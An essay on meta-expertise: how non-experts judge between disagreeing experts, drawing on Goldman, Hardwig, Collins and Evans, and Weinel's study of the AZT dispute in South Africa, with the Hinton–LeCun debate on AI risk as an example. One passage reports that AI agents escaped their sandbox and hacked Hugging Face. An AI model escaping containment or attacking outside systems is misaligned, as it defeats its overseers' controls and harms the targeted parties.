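# Meta-expertise: how non-experts judge between experts, and whether the skill carries over to AI systems

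## The problem of choosing between experts

Meta-expertise, a term coined by the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, is the ability to judge experts and their claims without sharing their expertise. Philosophers mostly study it in cases where two experts disagree and a listener who knows too little to settle the matter has to decide which to trust more. A patient faces this problem when two doctors recommend different treatments, and a juror faces it when each side calls its own expert witness.

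One public example, from the autumn of 2026, is the disagreement between Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun over the dangers of artificial intelligence. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the neural network technique behind today's AI systems. Hinton thinks an AI system could turn against people even if nobody means any harm. In pursuing whatever goal its users gave it, the system "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) quotes him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He puts the chance of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the *Guardian*. In October he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, as Constantin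 (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

Hinton and LeCun disagree even about what recent events show. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hinton says this is one of the things people dismissed as fantasy a few years ago that have now happened. LeCun says the agents did exactly what people asked them to do, and he blames the design of the sandbox.

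Non-experts cannot generally settle a disagreement between experts by studying the subject themselves. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) explained that everybody believes far more than they could ever check, and that much of the relevant evidence is open only to people with long training. Some people could not complete the training at all. Hardwig, who wrote that he had struggled with first-year calculus and lost, doubted that any amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity. Partial study is of limited help. Hardwig could follow a study of how mass media affect voters, but he could not tell whether its methods were sound. He also quotes Michael Polanyi and Harry Prosch on a layperson who somehow gets the use of an observatory. The layperson would probably break the instruments, and on getting a reading that contradicted the astronomers could rightly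 assume that the mistake was their own.

Hardwig allows that a talented person can stop depending on any given expert, but never on all of them at once. Even that looks doubtful in the dispute between Hinton and LeCun, because a listener who spent ten years learning the subject would end up in a field whose founders still disagree after several decades of study.

### Experts, reputations and non-experts

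In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman gave this task its current name, the novice/two-expert problem. He asks whether novices can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts more than the other. He assumes that time, cost or ability will keep them from becoming experts before they have to decide.

Goldman defines experts in a field as people who hold more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people do. They must also hold a substantial number of true beliefs in absolute terms, because avoiding a few common errors in a badly misinformed population doesn't make someone an expert. And they must be able to use what they know to answer new questions. Goldman also accepts a weaker sense of the word, which covers someone who knows the evidence and opinions in a field thoroughly but is largely wrong on its main questions.

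Critics dispute several parts of this. The clause about false beliefs is the easiest to give up. Michel Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* compares oncologists who are testing a new cancer drug with a herbalist who suspends judgement on all such experiments. The herbalist has no false beliefs about the drug and the oncologists may have several, but anyone who wanted to know about its side effects would ask the oncologists, because they have many more true beliefs about it.

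The absolute threshold is more contentious. The philosopher David Coady rejects it, and Croce gives a case that supports Coady, at least if the point of experts is to help laypeople. Emma belongs to a closed community that follows a faith healer, and she has read one introductory textbook of medicine. She can correct her neighbours' beliefs about illness, so on Coady's view she is the medical expert there, but on Goldman's she is not. Goldman's view seems better for deciding whom to trust. Thomas Grundmann points out in *Experts* that without a threshold, an expert could be slightly better than a very incompetent majority and still be wrong more often than right.

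Grundmann has a different worry about definitions based only on how reliably someone gets true answers. He imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can get an answer to any question in a moment from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max has many mathematical beliefs, almost all of them true, but he is clearly no mathematician, because he cannot work anything out himself. Goldman's requirement of skill helps to exclude Max, but perhaps not completely, since Goldman lets an expert consult outside equipment and data banks. The requirement is best read strictly, as an ability to reason from the evidence in the field.

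Being an expert is different from having the reputation of one. Goldman calls anyone widely believed to be an expert a "reputational expert", whether or not the belief is true. Grundmann holds that reputation is neither necessary nor sufficient for expertise, since some scientific geniuses go unrecognised and charlatans can be famous. This gap causes much of the listener's difficulty, because a listener can easily observe someone's reputation but not whether their beliefs are true. Hardwig preferred to define experts by their sustained and relevant inquiry rather than by the truth of their views, because even people in the field often cannot tell whose view is true. An outsider has a better chance of finding out who has done such inquiry. The two definitions can work together if Goldman's truth-based definition describes what the listener is looking for and long inquiry is treated as a sign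 of it.

A non-expert is anyone who cannot judge the disputed question from their own knowledge of the field. That includes experts in other fields, and sometimes experts in the same one. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to the theory that the result might call for. Physicists who do know the question at hand can test a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own. Goldman's novice cannot do this, because they either have no answers of their own or do not trust them enough to use them.

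### From Plato's doctor to blind trust

The problem is at least as old as Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), in which Socrates and Critias examine the idea that temperance is a knowledge of knowledge, which would let people see what they and others know and do not know. Socrates agrees that this would be a great benefit, since people could leave every task to those who understood it. But he doubts that anyone could have it, and gives the example of trying to tell a real doctor from an impostor.

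He argues that medicine is distinguished from other sciences by its subject, health and disease. Anyone who wants to test a doctor therefore has to examine what the doctor says and does about health and disease, and judge whether the words are true and the treatment is right. Nobody can do that without knowing medicine. He concludes that only another doctor can tell a doctor from a pretender, and that a general skill of recognising knowledge is of no use here without knowledge of medicine.

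Hardwig comes close to describing this problem when he discusses doctors. A patient may suspect that a doctor is incompetent, he writes, but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm it. Good questions will expose only the more obvious quacks. The patient can ask other doctors, but must then rely on their judgment too.

Unlike Socrates, Hardwig thought that the layperson's trust is still rational, because the layperson (B) has good reasons to believe that the expert (A) has good reasons to believe a proposition. B might know, for instance, that A has spent years on the relevant research. In Hardwig's view, this gives B a good reason to believe the proposition but no evidence that it is true, because the case for it is no stronger after B learns about A than before. He concluded that B should defer to A, even when an objection to A's view still seems good to B, because only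 people with A's training can tell whether the objection matters.

Goldman describes this position as holding that trust in experts is blind. The word comes from a later paper by Hardwig, published in 1991, which first calls such trust "at least partially blind" and then, as Goldman notes, drops the qualification. The label slightly overstates the view in the earlier paper, where B does have reasons. It fits much better when experts disagree. Hardwig grants that a layperson then has no method for deciding what to believe, and must either suspend belief or choose on some basis that is not rational. He adds that ranking the experts would help, where possible, but that even the best will sometimes disagree. In the case of a patient with conflicting medical opinions, he is sure only that the patient should not read up on the illness and then make the diagnosis.

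### Reasons about the expert

Goldman starts by distinguishing an expert's reasons for a conclusion (R), which are usually out of the novice's reach, from other reasons the novice may have for thinking that the expert's reasons are good (R*). Hardwig agrees with this much. Goldman adds that R* can be comparative. A novice may have grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than her opponent, without being able to weigh either set directly.

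He illustrates this with a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other about a crime. The juror did not see the crime and has no view about who committed it, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. In another of his examples, a driver rests in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. The driver may well believe the descriptions until they look up and discover that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. In both cases, the listener gets new information only about the speaker, but it is enough to change what they should believe about the crime or the traffic.

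Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, hold that people may trust what others tell them by default, without special information about the speaker. Goldman takes no firm position on this view because it would not help a listener choose between experts who contradict each other. Default trust applies equally to both experts, and the listener cannot believe both. Any reason to favor one has to come from evidence about the experts or about what other people think.

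Evidence about speakers may lead back to Socrates's objection, since checking whether someone has been right before seems to require knowledge of the field. Goldman responds by distinguishing esoteric claims, which a given person cannot check, from exoteric claims, which that person can. Which kind a claim is depends on the person and the time. His example is a prediction that people in Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. The claim was esoteric to an ordinary person in 2000, who could only have guessed whether it was true, but anyone on the streets of Santa Fe that day will be able to check it. If someone regularly gets such predictions right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person must have some way of knowing that other people lack.

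The same reasoning answers much of the argument in the *Charmides*, where Socrates assumed that only a doctor could judge whether a treatment was right. A patient who knows no medicine can still see who recovers, and can compare a doctor's patients with people who had no treatment. One recovery shows little, because many illnesses pass by themselves, but a pretender would find it hard to produce a long run of recoveries faster than those of untreated patients.

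Hinton's warning does not fit this pattern well. Anyone can understand it, so it is esoteric only in the sense that outsiders cannot assess whether it is true. Unlike the eclipse prediction, it has no date on which they could check it, and humanity's survival over the next few decades would be compatible with a risk of 10% to 20%. A listener could learn more from narrower claims by the same people if those claims can be checked by a set date.

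Evidence about experts can help establish whether a speaker is competent, whether the speaker is honest, and whether experts can answer the question at all. Competence means knowing the field and having applied that knowledge properly to the question. Hardwig lists several reasons to doubt an expert's honesty, such as a personal stake in the outcome, a refusal to admit a mistake, or a wish to protect colleagues. He observes that these doubts weigh more with laypeople than with the expert's peers, who can test a biased colleague's arguments instead of taking them on trust. The last point matters in cases like that of Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who claimed to read people's characters from the shape of their skulls. As Grundmann says, Gall was never an expert on this, because nobody can competently judge personality that way, however much they study skulls.

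People often confuse these matters in real disputes. When LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", he questioned their motives, which even if true would not show that they lack competence. 凤凰网 reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, objected to Hinton's extinction figure on different grounds. He said that it rests on neither science nor research, and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist gives it. One can accept this and still think that Hinton understands neural networks as well as anyone alive. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, and had given a number to convey that the danger is real and serious.

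Goldman names five sources of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts: the arguments they give, the agreement of other experts, third-party appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks this evidence can sometimes justify a choice but often will not. The philosopher Neil Levy doubts that novices can use it well enough to escape scepticism.

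## Collins and Evans's kinds of meta-expertise

While Goldman asks what a non-expert can infer from evidence about experts, Collins and Evans, of Cardiff University, ask what the people doing the judging know and how they came to know it. In their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*, they set out the possibilities in a chart, the "periodic table of expertises", with one row for meta-expertise. Their term covers even the everyday caution that people use with salespeople and politicians, whereas Goldman uses "meta-expert" only for someone who knows who the experts in a field are.

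### Who should take part in technical decisions

The chart grew out of an argument about how large a part the public should have in technical decisions. According to *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002), people in the 1950s and 1960s let scientists speak with authority in their own fields and often in others, and technical decisions came from the top down. From the early 1970s, sociologists showed that social influences, as well as experiments and theories, help to settle scientific disputes. This made scientists look more like other people and strengthened the case for giving the public a larger part in decisions about matters such as nuclear power and food safety. Collins and Evans accepted that case but thought nobody had worked out where the public's part should end, which they called the "Problem of Extension". They asked why anyone should value scientists' advice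 more than other people's if scientists have no special access to the truth.

Collins and Evans argued that specialists have long experience of their subject, and that this matters more than certificates. Their main example comes from Brian Wynne, a sociologist who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the Chernobyl disaster contaminated their hills. The farmers knew how sheep and rainwater behave on that land. Government scientists needed this knowledge but were reluctant to take the farmers' advice. Collins and Evans call the farmers experts in their own right and avoid the phrase "lay expertise", which they consider a contradiction.

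They also separate the farmers' knowledge from their stake in the outcome. If London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers, the financiers would have had an owner's say in what happened to the sheep, but the expertise would have stayed with the farmers.

The same principle sometimes counts against involving the public. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask used for carrying spent nuclear fuel, in front of spectators and television cameras. The flask survived, and the Board's chairman said that if this did not convince people, nothing would. Other experts pointed out that the Board had removed the rails beyond the point of impact, which might have pierced the flask, and the wheels of the flask's wagon, which might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. Viewers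 who saw the whole test could not have known that these details mattered.

### Expertise as membership of a group

Collins and Evans hold that most of what experts know is tacit knowledge, which nobody can fully write down and which people gain by spending time with those who have it. Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, therefore defines experts as people who have become full members of an expert group through such contact. He rejects definitions like Goldman's, which require true beliefs. Experts constantly disagree, he argues, so anyone using such a definition would first have to find out who was right. On his own definition, two physicists can disagree fiercely without either being less of an expert, and an astrologer can be an expert in astrology.

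Outsiders can apply this definition, like Hardwig's appeal to long inquiry, more easily than Goldman's. But it leaves out what they most want to know, such as whether a doctor's treatment works. Patients care about membership of the medical profession mainly as a sign of that. The definition also doesn't help an outsider choose between two full members of the same field, such as Hinton and LeCun.

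The stress on tacit knowledge explains why reading the scientific literature can mislead an outsider. Joseph Weber pioneered the search for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. By the mid-1970s most physicists had rejected his claims to have found them. In 1996 he published a paper linking his supposed detections to bursts of gamma rays from space. Collins asked physicists in the field about the paper and found that he was the only person who had read it. Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, explains that Weber's credibility had fallen so low that physicists ignored the paper, although to outsiders it looked like a potential Nobel Prize-winning contribution. A reader could not have learned about Weber's low credibility from the paper itself.

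### Learning to talk like a physicist

Collins and Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the field's language without that ability. The idea came partly from Collins's own career. He began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s he spent about ten years attending nearly all their conferences and workshops. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could discuss technical questions with them over lunch.

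He could also argue with them. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces part of a heated exchange he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins maintained that a 40-metre prototype had not taught the scientists enough about noise to build the large detectors with confidence, and Barish replied that it had. Collins had taken his argument from a disaffected LIGO scientist, so the exchange is better evidence that he could follow and defend a technical position than that he could develop one himself.

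Collins (2016) describes a test of this ability in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*. It is adapted from the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and another physicist in the field. The rules excluded mathematical questions, and a go-between forwarded all the emails to hide who had sent them. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

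This is good evidence that Collins understood the questions, since specialists were looking for mistakes and did not find enough to identify him. It is weaker evidence about interactional expertise in general, because the test compared one unusually dedicated sociologist with one physicist on seven questions and left out the mathematics that physicists use in much of their work. Collins also did not have to decide which side of a real dispute was right. In *Spot the physicist*, Physics World's reviewer of the 2007 book asks what it can mean to learn the language of a way of life in which one cannot fully take part.

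Collins and Evans argue that people learn about experiences they have never had all the time, by talking with people who have had them. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while most sighted people spend little time talking with blind people. If conversation is enough, blind people should be better at passing as sighted than sighted people are at passing as blind. Collins reports that in small experiments, blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time.

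Collins and Evans also propose a stronger hypothesis, that somebody with enough exposure to the talk of a field could match its practitioners in any test that uses only language. They admit that this is hard to prove or disprove. People who fail such a test may not have had enough exposure, and those who pass may have learned from more than talk.

In 2015, when Collins was attending only about one meeting a year, he took a larger test to see whether his knowledge had faded. He answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the average totals Collins reports.

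| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Other physicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

Collins again did almost as well as the specialists when specialists did the marking, and much better than the other physicists. For anyone choosing between experts, the most important marks came from the social scientists who did not know his work. They gave every group between 17 and 20, and rated the gravitational-wave physicists no higher than the social scientists. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the answers. On average they gave the gravitational-wave physicists 22 and everybody else 18, but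 one of them marked almost at random. Each of these groups had only two markers, so the exact figures mean little, but they fit Socrates's claim that one needs to know a subject to recognise good answers about it.

The 2015 test also showed that this kind of knowledge goes out of date. One question asked why physicists might put a future detector underground. Collins thought the physicists had answered it wrongly. After many inquiries, he found out that his own explanation had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists in the field had since changed their minds.

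Interactional expertise is of little use to most people who have to choose between experts, because it takes years to acquire and regular contact to maintain. Those who have it can also judge many questions in the field for themselves, so they are hardly non-experts any more. Plaisance and Kennedy (2014) wanted to loosen the concept so that more members of the public could take part in technical debates. Collins and Evans object that people could then claim a right to contribute just by using the term, without anyone having established that they knew the subject.

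### Judging the people or judging the subject

The 2007 chart lists five meta-expertises, divided mainly by whether people judge experts through knowledge of people and institutions or through some knowledge of the experts' subject. Ubiquitous discrimination and local discrimination use social knowledge to reach a technical conclusion, which Collins and Evans call "transmuted expertise". The other three, technical connoisseurship, downward discrimination and referred expertise, require at least some technical understanding.

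Ubiquitous discrimination is the everyday skill of judging whom to trust, applied to experts. People use the same skill when they put their savings in a bank rather than give them to a stranger. The best example of its use on a technical question concerns the 1969 Moon landings, which some people believe NASA staged on Earth.

Physical scientists tend to defend the landings with technical details, such as how high the astronauts bounced, how slowly the dust settled, and how radio contact was lost when the spacecraft passed behind the Moon. But ordinary viewers could not rule out that NASA had faked these effects. Even American astronauts, with their specialist knowledge, seriously considered whether the Soviet Union had faked the first spacewalk, in 1965, although they could see it on television.

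Anyone who knew about the Cold War had better evidence. The Soviet government would have been eager to expose an American hoax, but it never claimed there was one. Its silence is what one would expect if the landings were real, and would be very surprising if they were fake. The film, however, might look much the same to a layperson either way. A hoax would also have required a great many people to keep a secret, which anyone can see is unlikely. But few technical disputes offer such good social evidence, because few involve a rival with both the means and such a strong motive to expose a falsehood.

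Local discrimination is the same skill in people who live or work close to the experts. Residents near Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant in Cumbria, had many years to compare what its spokespeople said with what happened, and they came to distrust official assurances about safety. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, think this distrust was justified because the residents knew the plant's operators had not been completely open in the past. The residents needed no knowledge of radiation to reach this judgement, whereas the farmers' advice about grazing drew on real knowledge of sheep and pasture.

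The residents' distrust gave them a good reason to discount an assurance, but they could not learn from it how dangerous the plant was. People who have misled the public before may be telling the truth this time. Local knowledge bears more directly on a technical question when it reveals specific misconduct. For instance, if workers at a plant discover that someone has falsified measurements, they can report it without understanding the science, and scientists then have a reason to discard those measurements.

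Technical connoisseurship comes from using or commissioning the work of experts. An architect who has never laid a tile can often tell whether a bathroom is well tiled. Collins and Evans later extended the idea to people who use cars and computers, whose preferences help shape these products. Connoisseurship seems to work here because users can see much of what matters to them in the finished product. Patients are in a weaker position, since they may find a doctor's manner excellent without being able to tell whether the diagnosis was right.

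Downward discrimination is the ability to recognise that someone knows less than oneself. Collins and colleagues give the example of a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. It takes very little scientific knowledge to see the mistake. Downward discrimination can expose an incompetent pretender, but Goldman's novice knows less than either of the two experts and so cannot use it to choose between them.

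Referred expertise is experience in one field that helps someone judge work in another. The name comes from referred pain, as when a back injury makes a person's leg hurt. Collins and Evans were thinking of managers of large scientific projects outside their own specialty, who cannot do all the work they oversee but know from their own research what it takes to contribute to a science. The people they manage may still doubt their understanding. One gravitational-wave scientist complained that after two years the project manager still did not really understand what detecting the waves involved.

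Referred expertise is easy to overestimate. Collins and Evans argue that scientists commenting on fields distant from their own usually rely on simplified accounts of how the research went, and should count as members of the public in those fields. The non-specialist physicists' marks in 2015 support this, at least for detailed technical questions. These physicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists and had heard seminars on the subject, but the specialists rated their answers only slightly above those of the social scientists.

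The chart also has a row for three "meta-criteria", indicators of expertise that an outsider might look for: credentials, track record and experience. A set of notes on the book, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, describes experience as the best of them, though it does not guarantee competence. Requiring credentials or a track record in public debates would have excluded the sheep farmers, who had never taken part in such a debate. Collins considers all three criteria less important than a general knowledge of where in society to look for an answer, such as knowing to ask astronomers rather than astrologers about the stars.

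### Closeness to the experts

In 2011 Collins and his colleagues added two more kinds of social judgement. Domain-specific discrimination is the non-technical knowledge that experts use to judge one another. The physicists who ignored Weber's paper were using it. A scientist also used it in September 2015, during the first detection of gravitational waves, when Collins mentioned a very weird argument in an email. The scientist agreed that it was weird, but added that it was perhaps not so weird considering who had made it.

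Collins found this skill harder to keep up than his technical knowledge. The messages he saved from the first two days after the signal appeared came from 45 senders, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. He estimates that he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. He could fill a gap in his understanding of the physics with a short conversation, but it would have taken years to learn which of these people to take seriously and what biases they had.

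Sociological discrimination means judging a technical dispute through specialist knowledge of how scientific communities work. Martin Weinel, a colleague of Collins and Evans, used it to argue that scientists were no longer seriously divided over the HIV drug AZT when South Africa's president claimed that they were. Collins and colleagues hold that such judgments normally require at least some interactional expertise in the field, although an outsider may be able to judge a dispute partially from formal measures such as citation counts.

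In 2016 they also split referred expertise into two kinds. Technical referred expertise applies the content of one field to another, such as using high-energy physics in the search for gravitational waves. This works only if the person also learns the language of the new field. Referred discrimination applies an understanding of how scientists behave from one field to another. An experienced manager knows, for example, that scientists who champion one approach often insist that their own idea is simple and ready to use and that everyone else's will fail. The manager can allow for this without mastering the new subject, though knowing when the scientists are right takes skill.

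Collins and his colleagues rank most of the social kinds by how close they bring the judge to the experts. Ubiquitous discrimination ranks lowest, local discrimination is somewhat better, and domain-specific discrimination should be the most reliable. This is discouraging for non-experts, because the people best placed to judge experts socially are other experts in the same field. Sociological discrimination partly solves this problem, but only for people with special training.

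The ranking is plausible, since people who are closer to the experts usually have more information. But Collins and his colleagues support it with case studies and have not measured how often each group judges correctly. Insiders also have more opportunities for prejudice. Gravitational-wave scientists, for example, judged their colleagues' results partly by past failures and inside information, but also by personality, nationality and the prestige of a university, some of which are poor guides to whether a result is right.

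The 2016 paper goes further and describes ubiquitous discrimination as "too unreliable to count as a contribution to the technical phase". The technical phase is the part of a public decision that is about finding out how the world works, while the political phase is about preferences and priorities. On this view, a scientific committee would leave the public's everyday impressions of experts out of its deliberations. Those impressions could still help a patient or a juror, who has to trust somebody and only needs to do better than chance.

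Collins sees more value in the skill when citizens use it to choose between fields. Two years after the verdict, he credited most citizens with a meta-expertise that usually helps them decide how much weight to give different kinds of experts. The two views are compatible, since choosing astronomers over astrologers requires much less knowledge than choosing between two astronomers. The markers in the 2015 test saw only anonymous answers, so they could not use social judgement, and the test does not settle whether laypeople can choose between experts in the same field.

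### Objections to the scheme

Many philosophers and psychologists would object to calling such ordinary abilities expertise, because they reserve the word for rare and hard-won skills. Collins replies that rarity depends on time and place. Nobody in England counts fluent English as an expertise, but in France it is a valuable skill, and driving was a specialist skill when cars were new. He does exclude abilities that no one has to learn from other people, such as wearing brown shoes.

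This is a good defence of treating language as an expertise, but it works less well for ubiquitous discrimination. Native speakers rarely fail at ordinary conversation, whereas adults with long experience of judging other people still fall for frauds and consult astrologers. They also get much less feedback than speakers, who soon notice when others do not understand them. Someone who trusts the wrong expert may never find out. Calling ubiquitous discrimination an expertise may therefore make it sound more dependable than Collins and his colleagues believe it is.

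A reviewer in American Scientist criticizes the 2007 book on different grounds, arguing that its scheme makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant to a problem, but less so when several specialties compete over it. This criticism applies to the dispute about AI and extinction, where knowing how neural networks learn may not be enough to predict how governments and companies will use them. A listener would have to decide which fields are relevant before looking for experts in them.

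Other critics thought that Collins and Evans had left out institutions and politics. The pair had said in 2002 that their paper dealt only indirectly with whether scientists, or the institutions that pass on their advice, deserve trust. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, objected to this division of the subject in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003). She argued that people acquire and use expertise within particular institutions and political cultures, so it is not simply something skilled individuals possess. She also thought that citizens take part in technical decisions to question how experts have framed an issue and to hold them to account, as well as to supply missing knowledge.

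Her criticism matters for meta-expertise because non-experts usually hear from experts through a ministry, a company or a newspaper, and have to judge whether it has chosen and reported its experts fairly. The Sellafield residents did this when they judged the plant's operators by their past conduct. Collins and Evans classify such judgements as local discrimination, but they say little about how to make them well.

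In *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, Wynne (2003) objected that Collins and Evans assumed that a public issue is a technical question. Somebody first has to decide what the issue is, and in his view the people who should take part in that decision are "in principle every democratic citizen". Wynne (2008) listed Collins and Evans among several critics who, he said, shared important misconceptions about his work.

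Collins and his colleagues eventually conceded much of this. In the 2016 paper they quote Wynne's phrase with approval and agree that any citizen may help decide which questions matter. They say technical experts should then decide which kinds of knowledge are needed to answer those questions. This can go wrong, as it did when government scientists treated the sheep farmers' problem as one about radioactive isotopes in soil and plants, which excluded the farmers. If the scientists had asked about the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pasture, they would have seen that the farmers had relevant knowledge.

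The scientists in this case misjudged where the relevant expertise lay. Collins and his colleagues concede that experts cannot always be relied on to get this right, but they do not think politicians and laypeople can either. They propose a panel of scientists from the fields concerned and social scientists who understand how science works. They call the members "the Owls" because owls can turn their heads to look in opposite directions. Such a panel would probably have been more likely to notice the farmers' expertise. But somebody would have to choose the members, and a non-expert would then have to judge whether they had been chosen well.

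## Is the dispute live, and whose question is it?

Before choosing between two experts, a non-expert should find out whether people in the field still disagree. If the dispute is over, there is no need to compare the two sides' credentials and arguments. Many disputes that look open to outsiders ended years ago inside the field, and some never took place there. The skilled version of this check is called sociological discrimination. Its best-documented use is Martin Weinel's study of the HIV drug AZT in South Africa.

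### The AZT case

A clinical trial published in 1994 showed that AZT greatly reduces the risk of pregnant women with HIV passing the virus to their babies, and regulators in many countries approved the drug for that purpose. South Africa was about to offer it at pilot sites when the government shelved the plan in late 1998, citing cost. A year later President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason. In his *Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces* (1999), he spoke of "a large volume of scientific literature" alleging that AZT was toxic enough to endanger health. He urged members of the upper house to read it on the internet.

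Mbeki had found scientists who disagreed with the mainstream, had impressive credentials and had published in journals. Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, grants that these are reasonable things to look for. But Mbeki mistakenly took the existence of critical papers as proof of a live dispute, without asking how they related to the rest of the literature.

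Weinel looked for the critical literature by checking what the critics cited. Anthony Brink, a lawyer whose manuscript had first aroused Mbeki's interest in AZT, relied heavily on four papers. Weinel read the originals and found that the researchers supported giving AZT to pregnant women. Brink had quoted one team's worry that the drug might raise children's risk of cancer later in life, but left out the next sentence, which says that the need to prevent a potentially fatal disease should outweigh that risk. Another team had reported a small number of deaths that might be due to the drug, but still recommended that doctors keep using it.

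Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper, a 1999 review by Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos and colleagues, whose argument implied that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits. He contrasts it with "hundreds" that supported the drug. That figure is rough, since the one database search he describes returned 157 papers, but the published research clearly favoured AZT. In four placebo-controlled trials, the only side effect more common in babies exposed to AZT was a mild anaemia that cleared up within 12 weeks. One follow-up study tracked 234 uninfected children, about half of them exposed to AZT, for up to 5.6 years and found no harm.

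Even the single paper may have appeared after Mbeki's speech. Weinel's thesis treats it as available by October 1999, but his earlier paper, *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (2008), dates it to November.

A lone dissenter can be right, so Weinel also looked at what a reader could notice about the paper without knowing any pharmacology. It appeared in an obscure journal with a history of publishing fringe research. Although it was a review, it relied mainly on work from before 1994 and hardly mentioned the trials that followed. Other scientists rarely cited it, and the 2000 reviews of AZT's safety ignored it. Its main authors doubted that anyone had proved HIV exists, and none of them had done substantial research on the virus.

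Finally, Weinel checked what official bodies had concluded. An advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration had discussed AZT on 4 October 1999, three weeks before the speech. Its members noted that nobody could yet know the effects after 20 or 30 years, but they did not disagree about whether the benefits outweighed the risks. South Africa's own regulator reviewed the drug again after the speech and left its approval in place, and the World Health Organization continued to endorse it.

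By contrast, doctors had a real dispute for years about how early people with HIV should start drug treatment. National and international guidelines moved back and forth as new studies came out, until the evidence settled the question in 2015 in favour of starting immediately.

### Repeating the check

Most of what Weinel did is clerical work that a patient non-expert could copy:

1. Write down the exact claim, including what the drug or technology is for. Brink mixed up long-term treatment with AZT and the short course for pregnant women, which carry different risks.
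2. Ask the dissenters for their best sources, and read the conclusions in the original.
3. Search for recent trials and reviews, and count how many support each side.
4. Look at the dissenting papers for old references, obscure journals, authors who do no research on the subject, and a lack of citations from other researchers.
5. Find out what expert bodies in several countries have concluded.
6. If possible, ask someone who goes to the field's conferences whether anybody there still argues about it.

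Someone with only an hour should probably take the second and fifth steps, which need the least judgement. The fifth should cover more than one country. Weinel mentions the weedkiller 2,4,5-T, which British experts called safe for some time before changing their minds. Farm workers had disputed its safety, and many foreign regulators had already banned it.

The sixth step matters because scientists do not always publish their disagreements. Physicists ignored Joseph Weber's 1996 paper on gravitational waves and published no reply, so an outsider searching the journals would have found a startling claim that apparently nobody disputed.

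An earlier episode was even more confusing. In 1992 Weber lobbied the US Congress not to fund LIGO, arguing that his own, much cheaper detectors were just as sensitive. He could point to a 1984 paper with new calculations and a 1989 paper that seemed to confirm them. LIGO's supporters could point to a refutation published in 1992 by the physicist Leonid Grischuk. These papers made the dispute look live, but Grischuk's was meant for politicians. According to Weinel, physicists had already rejected Weber's claims at conferences in the 1980s and had not thought a written reply worth the trouble.

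### What the news can show

Newspaper readers can sometimes judge better than journal readers whether a scientific dispute is still live. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Fleischmann was a Fellow of the Royal Society with an outstanding record, and he still believed in cold fusion long after most scientists had given it up. Anyone who judged by credentials or past success would have sided with him. But Collins and Evans argue in their 2007 book that by the end of the 1990s, people who had only followed the story in the news could tell that scientists had tested cold fusion and rejected it.

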